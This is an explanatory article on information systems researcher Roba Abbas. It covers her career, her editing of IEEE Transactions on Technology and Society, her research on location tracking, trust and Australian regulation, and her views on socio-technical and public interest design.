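# Roba Abbas: Career, Research and Views on the Design of Technology

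## Who is Roba Abbas, and what posts has she held?

Roba Abbas is an Australian information systems researcher. She studies how people, organisations and technology work together, and how designers and lawmakers can account for all three when a new technology arrives. She has spent most of her academic career at the University of Wollongong. Much of her editorial and committee work has been for the Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT), part of the engineering association IEEE, whose members study how technology affects society and what responsibilities engineers have to the public.

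Two terms recur in her work. The first, "socio-technical system", means people, organisations and technology that affect one another, so that nobody can design one well without considering the others. In a supermarket self-checkout, for example, the scanner and scales are the technical part, but the checkout also depends on untrained shoppers, the one employee who watches all the machines, and the chain's rules for a bag that weighs too much. A faster scanner does little good if the employee cannot keep up with the alarms.

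A location-based service (LBS) is an application that combines the position of a device, person or object with other information to provide a service. For example, a phone app can list open pharmacies nearby by matching the phone's position with addresses and opening hours. Abbas (2010), in *An approach to studying location-based Services regulation in Australia*, named emergency management, employee monitoring and consumer convenience among the uses. Employee monitoring is problematic because the same kind of data that leads a driver to a pharmacy can show an employer how long the driver stopped there. Her research considers regulation because of this problem.

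### Degrees and posts

Abbas took her first degree at Wollongong, in information and communication technology with a major in business information systems. She graduated in 2006 with first-class honours and a place on the dean's merit list, according to a biography published by IEEE SSIT. Her honours thesis, written before she turned to research on location, dealt with the threat that publicly available data poses to critical infrastructure such as power and water networks.

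She completed her doctorate, also at Wollongong, in 2012, with funding from the Australian Research Council (ARC). Her thesis, *Location-based services (LBS) regulation in Australia* (2012), earned special commendations. It remains under embargo at the university, so readers have to rely on the papers she and her colleagues published to learn what she found.

She has also worked in industry, as a product manager at Internetrix in Wollongong, according to her biographical note in Abbas, Hamdoun and colleagues' *Guest Editors' Introduction* (2021). She held the job from 2005 to 2010, starting before she had her honours degree and leaving before she had her doctorate. She also worked on enterprise information architecture, which means planning how a large organisation stores, labels and shares its information, and led web design and development projects.

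Her academic posts are harder to date, because most of the biographies carry no year. After her doctorate she was an Honorary Fellow in Wollongong's Faculty of Engineering and Information Sciences, and by then she had lectured and tutored in information and communication technology. She then moved to the business side of the university. She was a lecturer in the School of Management, Operations and Marketing in April 2020, when Abbas and Michael (2020) wrote *The coronavirus contact tracing app won't log your location*, an article for the general public about Australia's pandemic app. A biography at The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, adds that she coordinated subjects in the school. By September 2021 she was also an academic program director, responsible for a whole degree programme.

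Abbas was later promoted to senior lecturer in operations and systems. *Roba Abbas*, an undated page on the video site IEEE.tv, lists that title and a visiting professorship at Arizona State University's School for the Future of Innovation in Society. IEEE SSIT's announcement of her 2023 appointment to a senior editorial post lists her teaching in information systems, operations management, human-centred design, e-business management, engineering design and logistics systems.

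She no longer holds the senior lectureship, although the IEEE.tv page still lists it. In August 2026, the University of Wollongong's *Experts Search* listed her as an Honorary Senior Fellow in the Faculty of Business and Law. It also listed her as the current chair of two SSIT committees, the Technical Activities Executive Committee and the Socio-Technical Systems Committee. She has chaired the latter since at least May 2023.

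### Work with Katina Michael and M.G. Michael

Abbas has written most of her work with others, including two regular co-authors from the start. One is Katina Michael, who came to Wollongong in 2002 after several years as a network engineer and planner at the telecommunications manufacturer Nortel. Michael directed a research group on location-based services at Wollongong from 2004 to 2009 and became a full professor there in 2015, according to *Katina Michael*, an older Arizona State University staff profile. She then held a joint professorship at Arizona State from 2018 to 2024, according to the Social Cyber Institute, where she is a director. IEEE SSIT's *Katina Michael Biography and Abstracts* (2026) lists her at the University of Sydney Business School.

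M.G. Michael, a co-author of papers on telecommunications regulation, describes himself on his website as a theologian and New Testament scholar with a particular interest in the Apocalypse of John. For some years he was an honorary associate professor in Wollongong's computing school, where he designed and taught courses on ethics, privacy and surveillance. According to a short IEEE SSIT biography, he also introduced the word "überveillance" into the privacy literature. It means constant surveillance by devices that people carry inside their bodies.

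The three began to publish together in 2009, with a conference paper on the location services that Australia's three leading telephone operators were selling. *The current state of commercial location-based service offerings in Australia* had a fourth author, Anas Aloudat, who in 2012 finished a doctorate on location services in disaster management. From 2008 to 2012 Katina Michael held an ARC grant of about A$192,000 for research on how Australia should regulate the location industry. The grant record, Research Data Australia's *Toward the Regulation of the Location-Based Services Industry*, does not name Abbas. But her doctorate was at least closely related to the grant, since Michael's profile at Arizona State lists it, alongside other students' theses, under almost exactly the grant's title. The profile dates the doctorate to 2013, a year later than Wollongong does.

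In 2011 Abbas and the two Michaels edited an issue of the *Journal of Cases on Information Technology* on the social implications of emerging technologies. In 2013 Abbas and Katina Michael edited the section on privacy and security in an encyclopedia of social network analysis. Abbas also continued to publish research during this period. *Sketching and validating the location-based services regulatory framework in Australia* (Abbas, Michael and colleagues, 2013) addressed regulation and included Rob Nicholls as a new co-author.

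Michael's profile lists at least a dozen chapters, articles and conference papers with Abbas between 2009 and 2018. Most concern location, but the later ones include a 2016 article on iris recognition and a 2018 conference paper on modelling floods in cities. The pandemic piece of April 2020 was still related to location, as it was about an app that could reveal whom people had met without recording where they had been. Abbas moved further from the subject when she and Katina Michael wrote in 2020 about public interest technology, which is technology designed and governed for the benefit of the public, with attention to groups it might harm or neglect. The next year they published with the computer scientist Jeremy Pitt on socio-technical design and on human control over AI. M.G. Michael, a regular co-author on location, is not an author of those three pieces.

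Abbas has written so much with others that it is hard to say which ideas are hers. She wrote the 2010 conference paper and her doctoral thesis alone, but the arguments in the joint papers belong to all the co-authors.

### Editing a journal on technology and society

Abbas also worked with Katina Michael on SSIT's publications. Michael was editor-in-chief of the society's *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* until 2017, and Abbas was at one time an associate editor there. Both then worked on *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* (TTS), the research journal that SSIT launched in 2020.

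SSIT goes back more than fifty years, to engineers who were criticized for bringing ethics into the profession. It had published the magazine since 1982 and sponsored an annual conference since 1989, but it had no research journal. *Celebrating the First Four Years of IEEE TTS* (Michael, Abbas and Roussos, 2023), an editorial by three editors of the journal SSIT later founded, reports that John Impagliazzo, the vice president responsible for publications, had hoped for a journal since 2014, and that other board members agreed SSIT would fall short of its mission without one. The founders also wanted a place where work that combines disciplines would be normal, because scholars who do such work face constraints in academic publishing that colleagues within a single field do not.

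Launching the journal took years, because it was a serious cost for a small society and needed IEEE's approval. In 2016 SSIT asked Katina Michael to lead a full proposal to the IEEE committee that oversees periodicals. The proposal passed through five stages, and in 2018 SSIT commissioned a market survey of IEEE readers, which IEEE requires for any new periodical. The first issue appeared in March 2020. Two larger IEEE societies, the Robotics and Automation Society and the Computer Society, co-sponsor the journal.

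The editors decide what counts as a suitable paper, and the editorial sets out their criteria under ten headings, which they call pillars. Some are broad, such as interdisciplinarity and human responsibility. Under the latter, Michael, Abbas and Roussos write that engineers with a new idea typically ask whether they can build it, and that authors in this field should also ask whether they should, and how to get the best outcome for everyone. Others work as actual conditions:

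- A paper must use or develop theory. This is what separates the journal from the magazine.
- Advocacy is welcome if primary evidence supports it. The journal has published independent researchers who spoke for residents of their own municipalities about new technology there.
- Authors who share data about people should have collected it with informed consent and removed identifying details. The editors do not condone web scraping or unauthorised surveillance of private communities.
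- The results should be something that others can act on, such as a design improvement, a policy recommendation or a data set for other researchers to build on.

Editors also look for single-theme special issues, often under guest editors, and recruit the people who handle submissions. In late 2023 the journal's leadership advertised for up to 30 associate editors and seven senior editors in IEEE SSIT's *Call for Senior Editors and Associate Editors* (2023).

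Abbas was a co-editor of TTS by September 2021. In October 2021 she and Michael gave a talk at an IEEE conference on what prospective authors should know before submitting to an interdisciplinary journal. The recording is on IEEE.tv under the title *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*. On 9 May 2023 she became Co-Editor-in-Chief alongside Michael, who had begun a second three-year term. The society's board had approved shared editorships for all SSIT publications because submissions were rising and the publications were growing internationally. In the announcement Michael praised Abbas as "a leading voice in the socio-technical field". The two had by then been publishing together for fourteen years, so his praise is not an independent measure of her standing.

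In the same announcement, Abbas said she wanted to improve the journal's processes, procedures and production, and to help make TTS "a recognized interdisciplinary journal within the IEEE and beyond". She also said she believed in collaboration and ethics in socio-technical studies, and would advocate for research on how to deploy socio-technical systems responsibly.

In the four years to the end of 2023, TTS published 16 issues with 112 articles, including editorials and calls for papers. Eleven special issues appeared in that time, and the yearly page budget grew from 192 to 352. "Ethics" was an index term for 37 of the articles and "AI" for 36, about a third each. Abbas was Co-Editor-in-Chief for less than eight months of this period. Most of the growth came before her appointment, though she was already a co-editor for part of that time.

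The journal gained outside recognition towards the end of the founding editors' time and after it. In November 2025 Scopus, a large database of research literature, confirmed that it would calculate a citation score for the journal covering everything since 2020, according to IEEE SSIT's *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* (2025). Web of Science, its main competitor, has also added the journal to its index of emerging sources, for articles published after 2023, according to IEEE SSIT. Both databases cover thousands of journals, so being included is more a basic requirement than an honour. Still, many universities consult these indexes when they assess their researchers, and a young interdisciplinary journal would find it hard to attract authors without them.

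New editors took over TTS in January 2026. Michael was completing her second term, and the post now runs for three years and can be renewed once, according to IEEE SSIT's *Call for EIC/Co-EICs of IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* (2024). The new editor-in-chief is George Roussos, a professor of pervasive computing at Birkbeck College in London and the third signatory of the four-year editorial. His co-editor-in-chief is Jordan Richard Schoenherr, a psychologist at Schreiner University who has written a book on ethical AI. Both were already senior editors of TTS and applied as a pair, as Michael remarked in IEEE SSIT's *New EIC/Co-EIC of IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society Appointed* (2025).

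## What did her research on location tracking find?

Abbas's doctoral research dealt with the shortage of suitable rules in Australia for commercial services that could track people. She and her co-authors found that young adults would share their location with some people and not others, depending largely on trust. They also found that Australian law did not deal adequately with location data. Her thesis, subtitled *a socio-technical approach*, is embargoed, so these findings come from papers published between 2009 and 2015.

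Several of those papers came from an Australian Research Council grant prompted by the spread of mobile phones. Australians were among the world's heaviest adopters, according to Research Data Australia, and people were only beginning to realise how much sensitive location information their phones generated. Little information existed about the Australian market, so Abbas and colleagues began in 2009 by finding out which location services were on sale. They examined those offered by the mobile operators Telstra, Optus and Vodafone, and the situations in which customers would use them.

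In her 2010 conference paper, Abbas reviewed positioning technology, the companies involved in delivering location services, and the rules that applied to them. She concluded that the services had developed faster than the rules, and that researchers had given too little thought to social and ethical effects and to practical safeguards. She proposed studying the technology, its users and the law together. This makes practical sense because early location services depended on the telephone operator to locate a phone, but a phone with GPS can find its own position. A rule that binds only operators would therefore not cover many of the companies that now hold the data.

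### What young people said about being tracked

The most detailed evidence about users comes from five focus groups held at Wollongong in May 2009. *Monitoring people using location-based social networking and its negative impact on trust* (Fusco, Michael and colleagues, 2011) reports the results. Abbas was the last of its four authors. Each group had about 15 active participants, or roughly 75 in all. They were third-year computing students taking a compulsory subject on professional practice and ethics. Most were between 18 and 22, and about 40 per cent were international students, mainly from China and Singapore.

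The moderators showed the students a video of Google Latitude, an application that let people see where their friends were, and defined trust for them. They then presented scenarios in which a relative, friend, employer, company or government agency could look up someone's location. The students were generally willing to share their location with family and close friends, but reluctant to share it with co-workers, companies or government. This was partly because giving data to a company or agency meant giving it to the strangers who worked there. Some would share their location with government in an emergency.

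They thought it was reasonable for an employer to track a truck driver or a pizza courier, but not someone at a desk. Some thought an employer was entitled to know where staff were during paid hours, and objected only if the tracking continued afterwards.

The students disagreed more about parents tracking their children. Almost everyone agreed that a parent should be able to find a child in an emergency, and one student thought an app would calm his mother when he was out late at a club. Another, whose parents were about to leave the country, expected them to check on her constantly and said she would take it as a sign of distrust. Several argued that children whose parents always know where they are never get the chance to earn their parents' trust. The students could not agree on the age at which tracking should stop, and some thought maturity mattered more than age. One asked whether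 parents who tracked a child without consent would be breaking the law, a question that Fusco and colleagues left for further research.

The students most often said that tracking would damage trust, and they saw no way it could build trust. Two people have to trust each other before they agree to share their locations. After that, a person gains no trust by being where she said she would be, but has to explain herself if she is somewhere else.

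This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Only a small minority of the students had used such an application, so most were predicting how they would feel. The authors chose a convenient sample and warned against generalising from it to other ages, races or genders. They held the groups in the tenth week of the ethics subject because students would by then be good at spotting ethical problems, but such students may also raise more objections than other people would. (The authors suspected the opposite about newcomers to the technology, whose reactions they thought might have been more extreme in both directions.)

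The definition of trust is also a problem. Fusco and colleagues draw on a standard account in which trust exists "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". If trust means relying on someone without checking, then checking their location on a map replaces trust almost by definition. The groups are more useful for showing the distinctions people drew, such as between working hours and free time, than for measuring how much harm tracking does.

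In her sole-authored study *The social implications of location-based services* (2011), Abbas drew more directly on actual experience. Young adults logged their own movements by GPS for two weeks, wrote a diary entry every day and reflected on the exercise. She also asked them to consider whether they would let a partner, parent, friend, employer or stranger track them.

Their willingness depended on how much they trusted the person, whether they saw a threat to their privacy, how much control they wanted to keep, and whether they feared for their safety. These factors are separate, so someone may trust her partner completely and still want to decide when he can see where she is. Unlike the focus groups, the participants at least had a record of their own movements in front of them. But their answers about what they would allow cannot show how they would behave once a parent or a manager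 had the log.

Both studies concerned people who had been told about the tracking. A survey by the Australian communications regulator, ACMA, found that many ordinary users were less well informed. According to iTnews' *ACMA targets privacy gap in location services*, 46 per cent of respondents did not know what data sharing a location service involved, and the same proportion did not know they could turn such services off. The heaviest users were less likely than others to understand how to protect themselves. Over half of respondents were worried about where their data went and who owned it. A person who does not know who receives her location cannot decide whom to trust with it, so Abbas's findings about willingness apply only where the user has a real choice.

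### Secret tracking by people one knows

Two papers considered people who have no choice about being tracked because they do not know it is happening. Abbas, Michael and Michael raised the problem at a 2010 conference in *Demonstrating the potential for covert policing in the community*, and Abbas, Michael and colleagues (2011) developed it as a teaching case in *Emerging forms of Covert Surveillance Using GPS-Enabled Devices*. Ordinary people could now buy GPS loggers, camera phones and small radio tags and use them for what had once been police work. A husband who hides a logger in his wife's car has neither the training nor the rules that guide a police officer following a suspect, and Abbas and her colleagues found few laws or ethical guidelines on what he was allowed to do.

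They explored five relationships: partners, parent and child, employer and employee, friends, and strangers. They took these categories from a Canadian study of privacy on social networks and adapted them to physical encounters. They used existing research to construct a scenario for each relationship. The scenarios are not records of actual misuse, so they cannot show how common secret tracking was. But they help identify the situations a law would need to cover, several of which involve no company.

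### What Australian law covered

In 2013 Abbas and colleagues drew up a conceptual framework of the themes and challenges that regulation of location-tracking technology should address. They then outlined Australia's existing rules and checked them against the framework to find what needed improving.

The Australian rules consisted of legislation on privacy, telecommunications, surveillance and national security, along with self-regulatory industry guidelines for location-service providers. All of these could apply to a single phone. Privacy law might apply to the company that stores its location records, telecommunications law to the network, surveillance law to a person who secretly follows the owner, and national security law to an agency that wants the records. Abbas and colleagues concluded that even together these rules did not deal adequately with location services or location data.

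In the next study, *Key government agency perspectives on location based services regulation*, Abbas, Michael and colleagues (2015) analysed official statements from Australian privacy and emergency agencies and described how the country makes policy. The pairing was sensible because emergency services want to find callers as fast as possible, while privacy agencies have to consider what happens to the location data afterwards. Official statements are limited as evidence because they give the position an agency is prepared to defend in public and may leave out doubts among its staff.

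In 2024 the Australian Parliament amended the Privacy Act to let people sue over serious invasions of privacy, a right that took effect in June 2025. The Act's older rules bind agencies and organisations and don't cover people managing their own family affairs, but the new right can be used against private individuals. The hidden logger in the car could therefore now lead to a claim for damages. The amendment did not require consent for collecting precise location-tracking data, a proposal the government had accepted in principle in 2023. The Australian Law Reform Commission had recommended a right to sue in 2008, before any of these papers appeared, so the new right should not be credited to Abbas and her colleagues.

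### The ethics of watching and trusting

Abbas and the two Michaels published two papers on ethics in 2014, when about 85 per cent of handsets had a GPS chip. In *The regulatory considerations and ethical dilemmas of location-based services (LBS)*, Abbas, Michael and Michael (2014) reviewed the existing literature. They concluded that research on regulation should consider technical, social and environmental factors together, and that the people and organisations with a stake in location services should take part in regulating them.

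The second paper, *Using a Social-Ethical Framework to Evaluate Location-Based Services* (Abbas, Michael and Michael, 2014), is much more detailed. It takes two main dilemmas from the literature. Someone may disclose a person's location without permission, and more monitoring may lead to unjustifiable surveillance. Earlier work had grouped the social effects of location services under control, trust, privacy and security. Abbas and her co-authors concentrate on control and trust because they think other researchers had neglected them.

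Their discussion of control begins with the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a circular prison in which an inspector at the centre can see every cell without being seen. Prisoners who know he may be looking start to discipline themselves. A phone that reports its position has a similar effect without the building, and its owner helps collect the data. Monitoring data trails is also much cheaper than watching people, because computers do most of the work.

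Individuals as well as governments can exercise this kind of control. Abbas and her co-authors cite the geographers Dobson and Fisher, who used the word "geoslavery" for one person secretly or coercively monitoring and controlling where another goes. They do not think the solution is for citizens to record the authorities in return. This might restrain the state, but it would also create many "little brothers" who could misuse what they record.

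Abbas and her co-authors do not regard all monitoring as sinister. They judge it by its purpose and by how people use the system. Families, for example, use GPS to find relatives with dementia, a subject Abbas returned to in 2022. The sociologist David Lyon describes surveillance as involving both care and control.

They distinguish between citizens' trust in the state, customers' trust in companies and people's trust in one another. Their best account of how tracking does damage is a passage about the workplace that they quote from the philosopher John Weckert. In it, an employer who does not trust the staff monitors them, which lowers trust further and creates a demand for more monitoring. This could explain why tracking tends to grow after an employer introduces it.

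They go too far when they write that trust, once compromised, cannot be repaired. The interview study they cite supports only the claim that it will be hard to win back. The difference matters for regulation because a company that can regain its customers' trust has a reason to admit a breach and change its practices.

Their framework is meant to go beyond information ethics, which they describe as asking whether an organisation collects, stores and shares information properly. They also want to know how a service changes society. An assessor would consider four themes:

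- the human purpose of the service
- what is moral
- how justice is upheld
- the principles that guide how people use the technique

Under these themes, the assessor would look at the people involved, how they interact with the system, their concerns and expectations, and culture, religion, rules and norms. The assessor would also consider fairness and who benefits or suffers. Abbas and colleagues call this account preliminary. They left it to later research to test the framework and explain how to use it in an assessment.

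### A parent tracking a child

Suppose the parents of a thirteen-year-old want to put a tracking app on her phone because she has started walking home from school alone.

Their purpose is to know that she gets home safely, which justifies tracking her for perhaps half an hour on school days. If they also want to know whom she visits on Saturday, that is a second purpose and needs its own justification.

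The moral question is harder because the evidence is mixed. Abbas and colleagues cite a study of families by Boesen and others, in which parents said their children behaved better after a period of tracking. They also cite Marx and Steeves, who argue that children develop self-control when adults gradually trust them more. Both could be right, since a child may behave well because she knows her parents are watching, yet not learn to control herself when they aren't.

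Justice concerns who gains and who loses. The parents gain peace of mind and the app's provider may gain a record of their daughter's movements, while she loses some privacy. She probably has the least say, though she has the most at stake. Under a fair arrangement, she would at least be told about the app and be able to object to it.

The family then needs principles for using it. They might agree to turn it on only for the walk home, keep her brother from looking, and stop after a term if nothing goes wrong. Some students in the focus groups wanted similar ground rules between siblings.

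Abbas and colleagues also repeat three questions from earlier work by Perusco and others: whether trust is already low, why anyone would consider tracking if trust is not low, and whether tracking would build trust or destroy it. If these parents already trust their daughter, the best remaining reason to track her is an emergency. Even then the app may fail, because a child who resents it can switch it off, and her parents will be unable to find her when she is in trouble. The students also pointed out that a dot on a map does not show whether the child is safe.

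These answers favour brief, open tracking with an end date. But the framework does not determine that result, because it gives no way to weigh the girl's privacy against her safety. Parents on a more dangerous street could consider the same themes and decide to track their daughter all day. Abbas and colleagues accept that judgements of right and wrong vary with people's beliefs and experience, and cite earlier work by Michael and others in which the same tracking application could seem both ethical and unethical. The framework can help a family notice what they have overlooked, but they must still decide how much risk to accept.

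## How does she think technology should be designed?

Abbas thinks that designers should plan a technology together with the work, rules and relationships around it, and that the people it affects should take part. In *Socio-Technical Theory*, Abbas and Michael (2023) trace the idea of planning these things together to the Tavistock Institute in London in the 1950s, and review the design methods that followed and criticisms of those methods.

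The theory began in 1951, when two of the Tavistock researchers, Trist and Bamforth, published a study of how power machinery had affected British coal mines. According to a summary by Xu and Gao (2024) in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, the machines affected labour relations, morale and miners' families as well as the work. Trist and Bamforth concluded that nobody could understand the miners' social situation without knowing the engineering details of the work underground.

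Industry at the time tended to treat a worker as an extension of the machine, or as a spare part. Managers split work into narrow tasks and appointed supervisors to oversee it. The Tavistock researchers wanted workers to have several skills and belong to self-regulating groups.

### Joint optimisation and its critics

The theory's central principle is joint optimisation, designing the social and technical parts of a system together instead of fitting people to a finished technology. Trist and his colleagues argued that the best result for the whole usually requires each part to be somewhat worse than it could be alone. At the supermarket self-checkout, for example, the chain might set the scales to tolerate larger errors. The scales would then catch fewer unpaid items, but the employee could keep up with the alarms.

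Designers also have to repeat the exercise. Socio-technical systems are open, meaning they exchange things with their surroundings, so a good fit can become a bad one when the law or the market changes. More than one design may work equally well.

Several scholars turned the principle into methods. The best known, Enid Mumford's ETHICS, gives people who are not technologists some control over the design of the computer systems they will use. In one version, they help diagnose what is wrong with the present system, set objectives for efficiency and job satisfaction, compare possible solutions, choose one, and evaluate it once it is running.

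Critics found that early practitioners had often not done what the theory required. Kelly, writing in 1978, examined founding studies and found that none of the projects had altered the technology. Four years later, Pasmore and others reviewed more than 130 experiments and found that only a few had redesigned it. Most had rearranged the staff around existing machines, even though the Tavistock researchers had objected to fitting people to machines. Abbas and Michael report these findings, along with Coiera's warning that researchers who are too hostile to technology will limit the theory's use.

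Xu and Gao argue that earlier projects designed the social side around fixed technology and processes, whereas AI systems can act with some autonomy and produce output that people cannot predict or explain. They want designers to pursue joint optimisation for individuals, organisations and society at once.

### From the workplace to the public

Most socio-technical projects concerned a department or a firm. In *Socio-Technical Design for Public Interest Technology* (2021), Abbas, Jeremy Pitt and Michael applied socio-technical theory to public interest technology (PIT). The field dates from 2016, when several charitable foundations commissioned a study on training technologists to work for the public. Its name is modeled on that of an older field, public interest law.

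The 2021 article presents PIT as an open ecosystem. Abbas, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Public Interest Technology for Innovation in Global Development*, describe its elements. At the centre is a purpose, which has to be a benefit to citizens and communities. The designer must then consider:

- the people with a stake in the project, and what they know from experience or training
- the values it should advance, such as justice and equity
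- law, policy and regulation
- the technology available for the task
- funding
- theories and design methods

These elements affect one another. The setting determines which laws and technologies matter. The values limit the choice of design method, because a team that wants to be accountable to vulnerable people needs a method that lets them hold the team to account. Individuals' views of a rule or product also contribute to public opinion, which can change the setting.

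Suppose a council wants to replace the telephone line for its community buses with a booking app. A conventional team might start with a list of functions and show passengers a version only near the end. A team using the framework would start by finding out who relies on the telephone, what privacy and disability law requires, and who will pay to maintain the app after the first grant runs out. It would treat access for people without smartphones as a requirement, and might well decide to keep the telephone line.

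The framework is useful as a reminder of what a team might forget. It does not rank the elements, so the council cannot use it to decide how much to spend on the telephone line if that means fewer buses. Abbas and her co-authors also tell teams to add whatever is missing and adapt the framework to their project. This flexibility also means that a failed project would hardly count as evidence against the framework.

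The article introduced a journal issue in June 2021, the first of three that grew out of a 2020 conference whose technical programme Abbas chaired. The second, on co-design, and the third, on anticipating the economic damage that technology can do, both appeared in September 2021. Two papers in the June issue deal directly with AI, according to Technology and Society's *Special Issue on Socio-Technical Design for Public Interest Technology* (2021): *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, by Sarah Dean and others, and *Z-Inspection: A Process to Assess Trustworthy AI*, by Roberto Zicari and others.

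### Designing with children and people with dementia

In co-design, the people who will use or be affected by a system help design it. Abbas, Hamdoun and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Designing the Future With Public Interest Technology*, say that designers should work "with" stakeholders and not "for" them. They also say designers should stay involved until the community can manage on its own, which is a longer commitment than most technology contracts allow.

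Unlike ordinary user testing, co-design treats users as partners and as experts on what using the technology is like. Robertson, Abbas and colleagues (2019), in *Engineering-Based Design Methodology for Embedding Ethics in Autonomous Robots*, contrast it with approaches in which an expert studies the user as a subject. The organisers have to choose suitable participants and techniques, and a place where people will talk freely.

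In *Engaging young children as application design partners* (2018), Abbas, Tootell and colleagues propose a method for including young children in design along with other stakeholders. They write that designers had made little use of young children's input because young children struggle to put their thoughts and preferences into words. When researchers first involved users in design, they mostly asked adults to test products. Later they began to treat users as partners and to accept that adults could not simply decide what technology children need. The abstract gives no results and no number of children, so it doesn't show whether the children's ideas improved an app.

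Abbas returned to location tracking in *Co-Designing Location-Based Services for Individuals Living With Dementia*. Abbas and Michael (2022) argue that most available trackers are mass-market products. A carer with little technical knowledge has to pick one, perhaps unaware of the privacy and consent problems. An estimated 487,500 Australians have dementia, and 70 per cent of them live in the community.

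They think the next generation of services could be more troubling. A city might use cameras on lampposts and machine learning to recognise a registered person by face or gait, notice signs of disorientation and send help. This could let people live independently for longer. But the same system could keep them under surveillance or shut them out of services, and they would have little power over those who run it.

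Abbas and Michael propose a dedicated care platform instead. People with dementia would design it with their carers and families, health professionals, police, technology companies, government agencies and others. The article is conceptual, with no study participants and no resulting platform. Its most useful suggestion is a small change in wording. Carers often say that a person with dementia is "wandering", but "walking about" is more accurate because the person usually has a reason for going out, such as looking for someone from the past. A designer who accepts this has to find out where people want to go as well as how to bring them back.

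Abbas and her co-authors hope that a platform could provide both safety and freedom. Sometimes it could, for example by alerting a carer only when someone seems lost. But a daughter may want to know where her father is all day, while he wants to walk to the shops unobserved. Even if both of them take part in the design, the designer still has to decide whose wishes to follow.

### A method for autonomous robots

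The 2019 paper by Robertson and colleagues is the most technical account of design that Abbas has put her name to. Its example is a capsule that a patient swallows so that a doctor can examine the gut without inserting an instrument. One version sends pictures to a doctor, who decides whether to stop the capsule or release medicine. The other, which is hypothetical, lets a computer decide. The method has five steps:

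1. **Bring people in early.** Before clinical trials, the engineers bring in patients, doctors, manufacturers, ethicists, funders and regulators to agree on what the device should do.
2. **Find the ethical issues.** The team identifies the laws and standards that apply, and the decisions that could hurt someone.
3. **Limit the machine's autonomy.** The designers narrow the range of decisions until they can show that the machine decides about as well as an ethical human would in the same setting.
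4. **Count the weaknesses.** They work out which failures, alone or in combination, would stop the device from delivering what the patient needs.
5. **Redesign.** They fix the weaknesses and count again.

For the third step, Robertson and colleagues suggest a version of Alan Turing's test in which the device would have to pass the examinations that a person must pass before carrying out the procedure. They think the capsule's autonomy would not need further limits, because it decides only whether to stop and whether to release medicine.

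They call the fourth step an analysis of exposure. The designer writes the device's output as a logical expression, using AND where the output needs every part and OR where one part can replace another. E₁ is the number of parts that would stop the output if they failed alone. E₂ is the number of pairs of parts that would stop it if both failed, leaving out any part already counted in E₁.

Suppose a device needs a camera and at least one of two batteries. The camera is the only part that can stop the device by failing alone, so E₁ = 1. The batteries are the only pair that must both fail to stop it, so E₂ = 1. Adding a second camera reduces E₁ to 0 but raises E₂ to 2, because the cameras are now such a pair too. For a machine that could endanger someone's life, Robertson and colleagues say it would be reasonable to require both numbers to be below 1, which in practice means zero.

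They prefer to count the parts that can fail rather than use a standard risk assessment, in which experts multiply the probability of an accident by the harm it would do. Experts may overlook a hazard or a weakness, and they often cannot justify the probabilities they choose. The count does not require estimates of probability.

But the capsule does badly on this measure. In both versions, a failure of the battery, lights, camera or transmitter is enough to stop the pictures. The autonomous version no longer depends on a doctor who may be tired or badly trained, but it adds an internet connection and a remote computer, which Robertson and colleagues regard as large sources of exposure. They say an autonomous design should be no more exposed than one under human control. They give no totals for the two capsules, but their description suggests that the autonomous one would fail this test without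 a redesign. They propose some improvements, such as powering the capsule wirelessly from outside the body.

The count also depends on how the designer defines failure. Robertson and colleagues define it as not delivering an output. A capsule that releases medicine in a healthy part of the gut has still delivered an output, so the mistake would show up in the analysis only if the designer had specified what counts as a correct release.

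They describe the paper as conceptual, and drew on their own experience and on interviews with experts in the field. They left the choice of co-design techniques for later, so the method is much more developed for counting failures than for working with patients.

### Who decides what the public wants?

By March 2024 Abbas had turned to the practical problem of starting a PIT project. She signed ten recommendations with Michael, Pitt, Dinara Davlembayeva of Cardiff University and Savvas Papagiannidis of Newcastle University, after a workshop in September 2023. They are for project leaders to use before work begins, partly to find out whether the project is feasible at all. The most concrete are:

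- List the people the project affects directly and indirectly, then work out who can realistically contribute with the time and money available.
- Agree on what "public interest" means in this particular setting.
- Find out which terms and frameworks the team members already use, so that nobody reinvents them under a new name.
- Decide what the project will produce and what outcome the stakeholders would accept.

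This is sensible advice, especially the point about who can realistically take part, since a long list of stakeholders is of little use if many of them cannot attend meetings. The authors say they have not validated the recommendations.

Two of the four require agreement, which is a problem because people who take part in a project may want incompatible things, and talking can make matters worse. In their review of socio-technical theory, Abbas and Michael cite earlier research on cases where participants could not reach a consensus and moved further apart. Someone then has to decide whose interest counts as the public's, and powerful organisations are often keen to do so. Abbas, Hamdoun and colleagues mention Jigsaw, a Google company whose claims to serve the public raised questions about who benefits and who owns the data.

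In *Public Interest Technology, Citizen Assemblies, and Performative Governance*, an editorial in the September 2021 issue of *Technology and Society*, Pitt, Michael and Abbas accept that there is no absolute answer to who decides what the public interest is. They regard it as something that people construct by dealing with one another, which also makes it easy to manipulate. A company can present its own interest as the public's, and a government can adopt a policy to get headlines without trying to solve anything. Measurement does not remove the difficulty, because somebody has to choose the measure, such as an index of income inequality for a social justice project.

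Pitt, Michael and Abbas argue for citizen assemblies, in which members of the public meet, in person or online, to examine a problem and recommend what to do about it. They hope the recommendations will represent what the public really wants. They also object to laws that could discourage such meetings. Their example is a British elections bill that would have counted the whole cost of a joint campaign against every organisation involved. They feared this would deter groups from supporting online assemblies.

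An assembly is a better judge of the public interest than a company with a product to sell, and its members can change their minds when they hear from people unlike themselves. But somebody has to choose the members and the question, and decide whether the recommendations are binding. A vote can settle a disagreement, but PIT is supposed to protect groups that a majority may neglect. Someone with advanced dementia might be unable to follow the debate about a tracker she would have to wear. She would need a representative, and her family, her doctor and the police could each claim to know what she would want.

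## What has she said about automated decisions and AI?

Abbas's most detailed work on automated decisions is a case study of Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that automatically issued welfare debts, many of them false. *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2024) traces the scheme from 2014 to 2023 and draws lessons for other large government computer systems. Her writing on AI is mostly about cybersecurity and mostly dates from 2023. In both areas, she and her co-authors want people to check what machines decide, but the welfare case provides much better evidence that such checks are needed.

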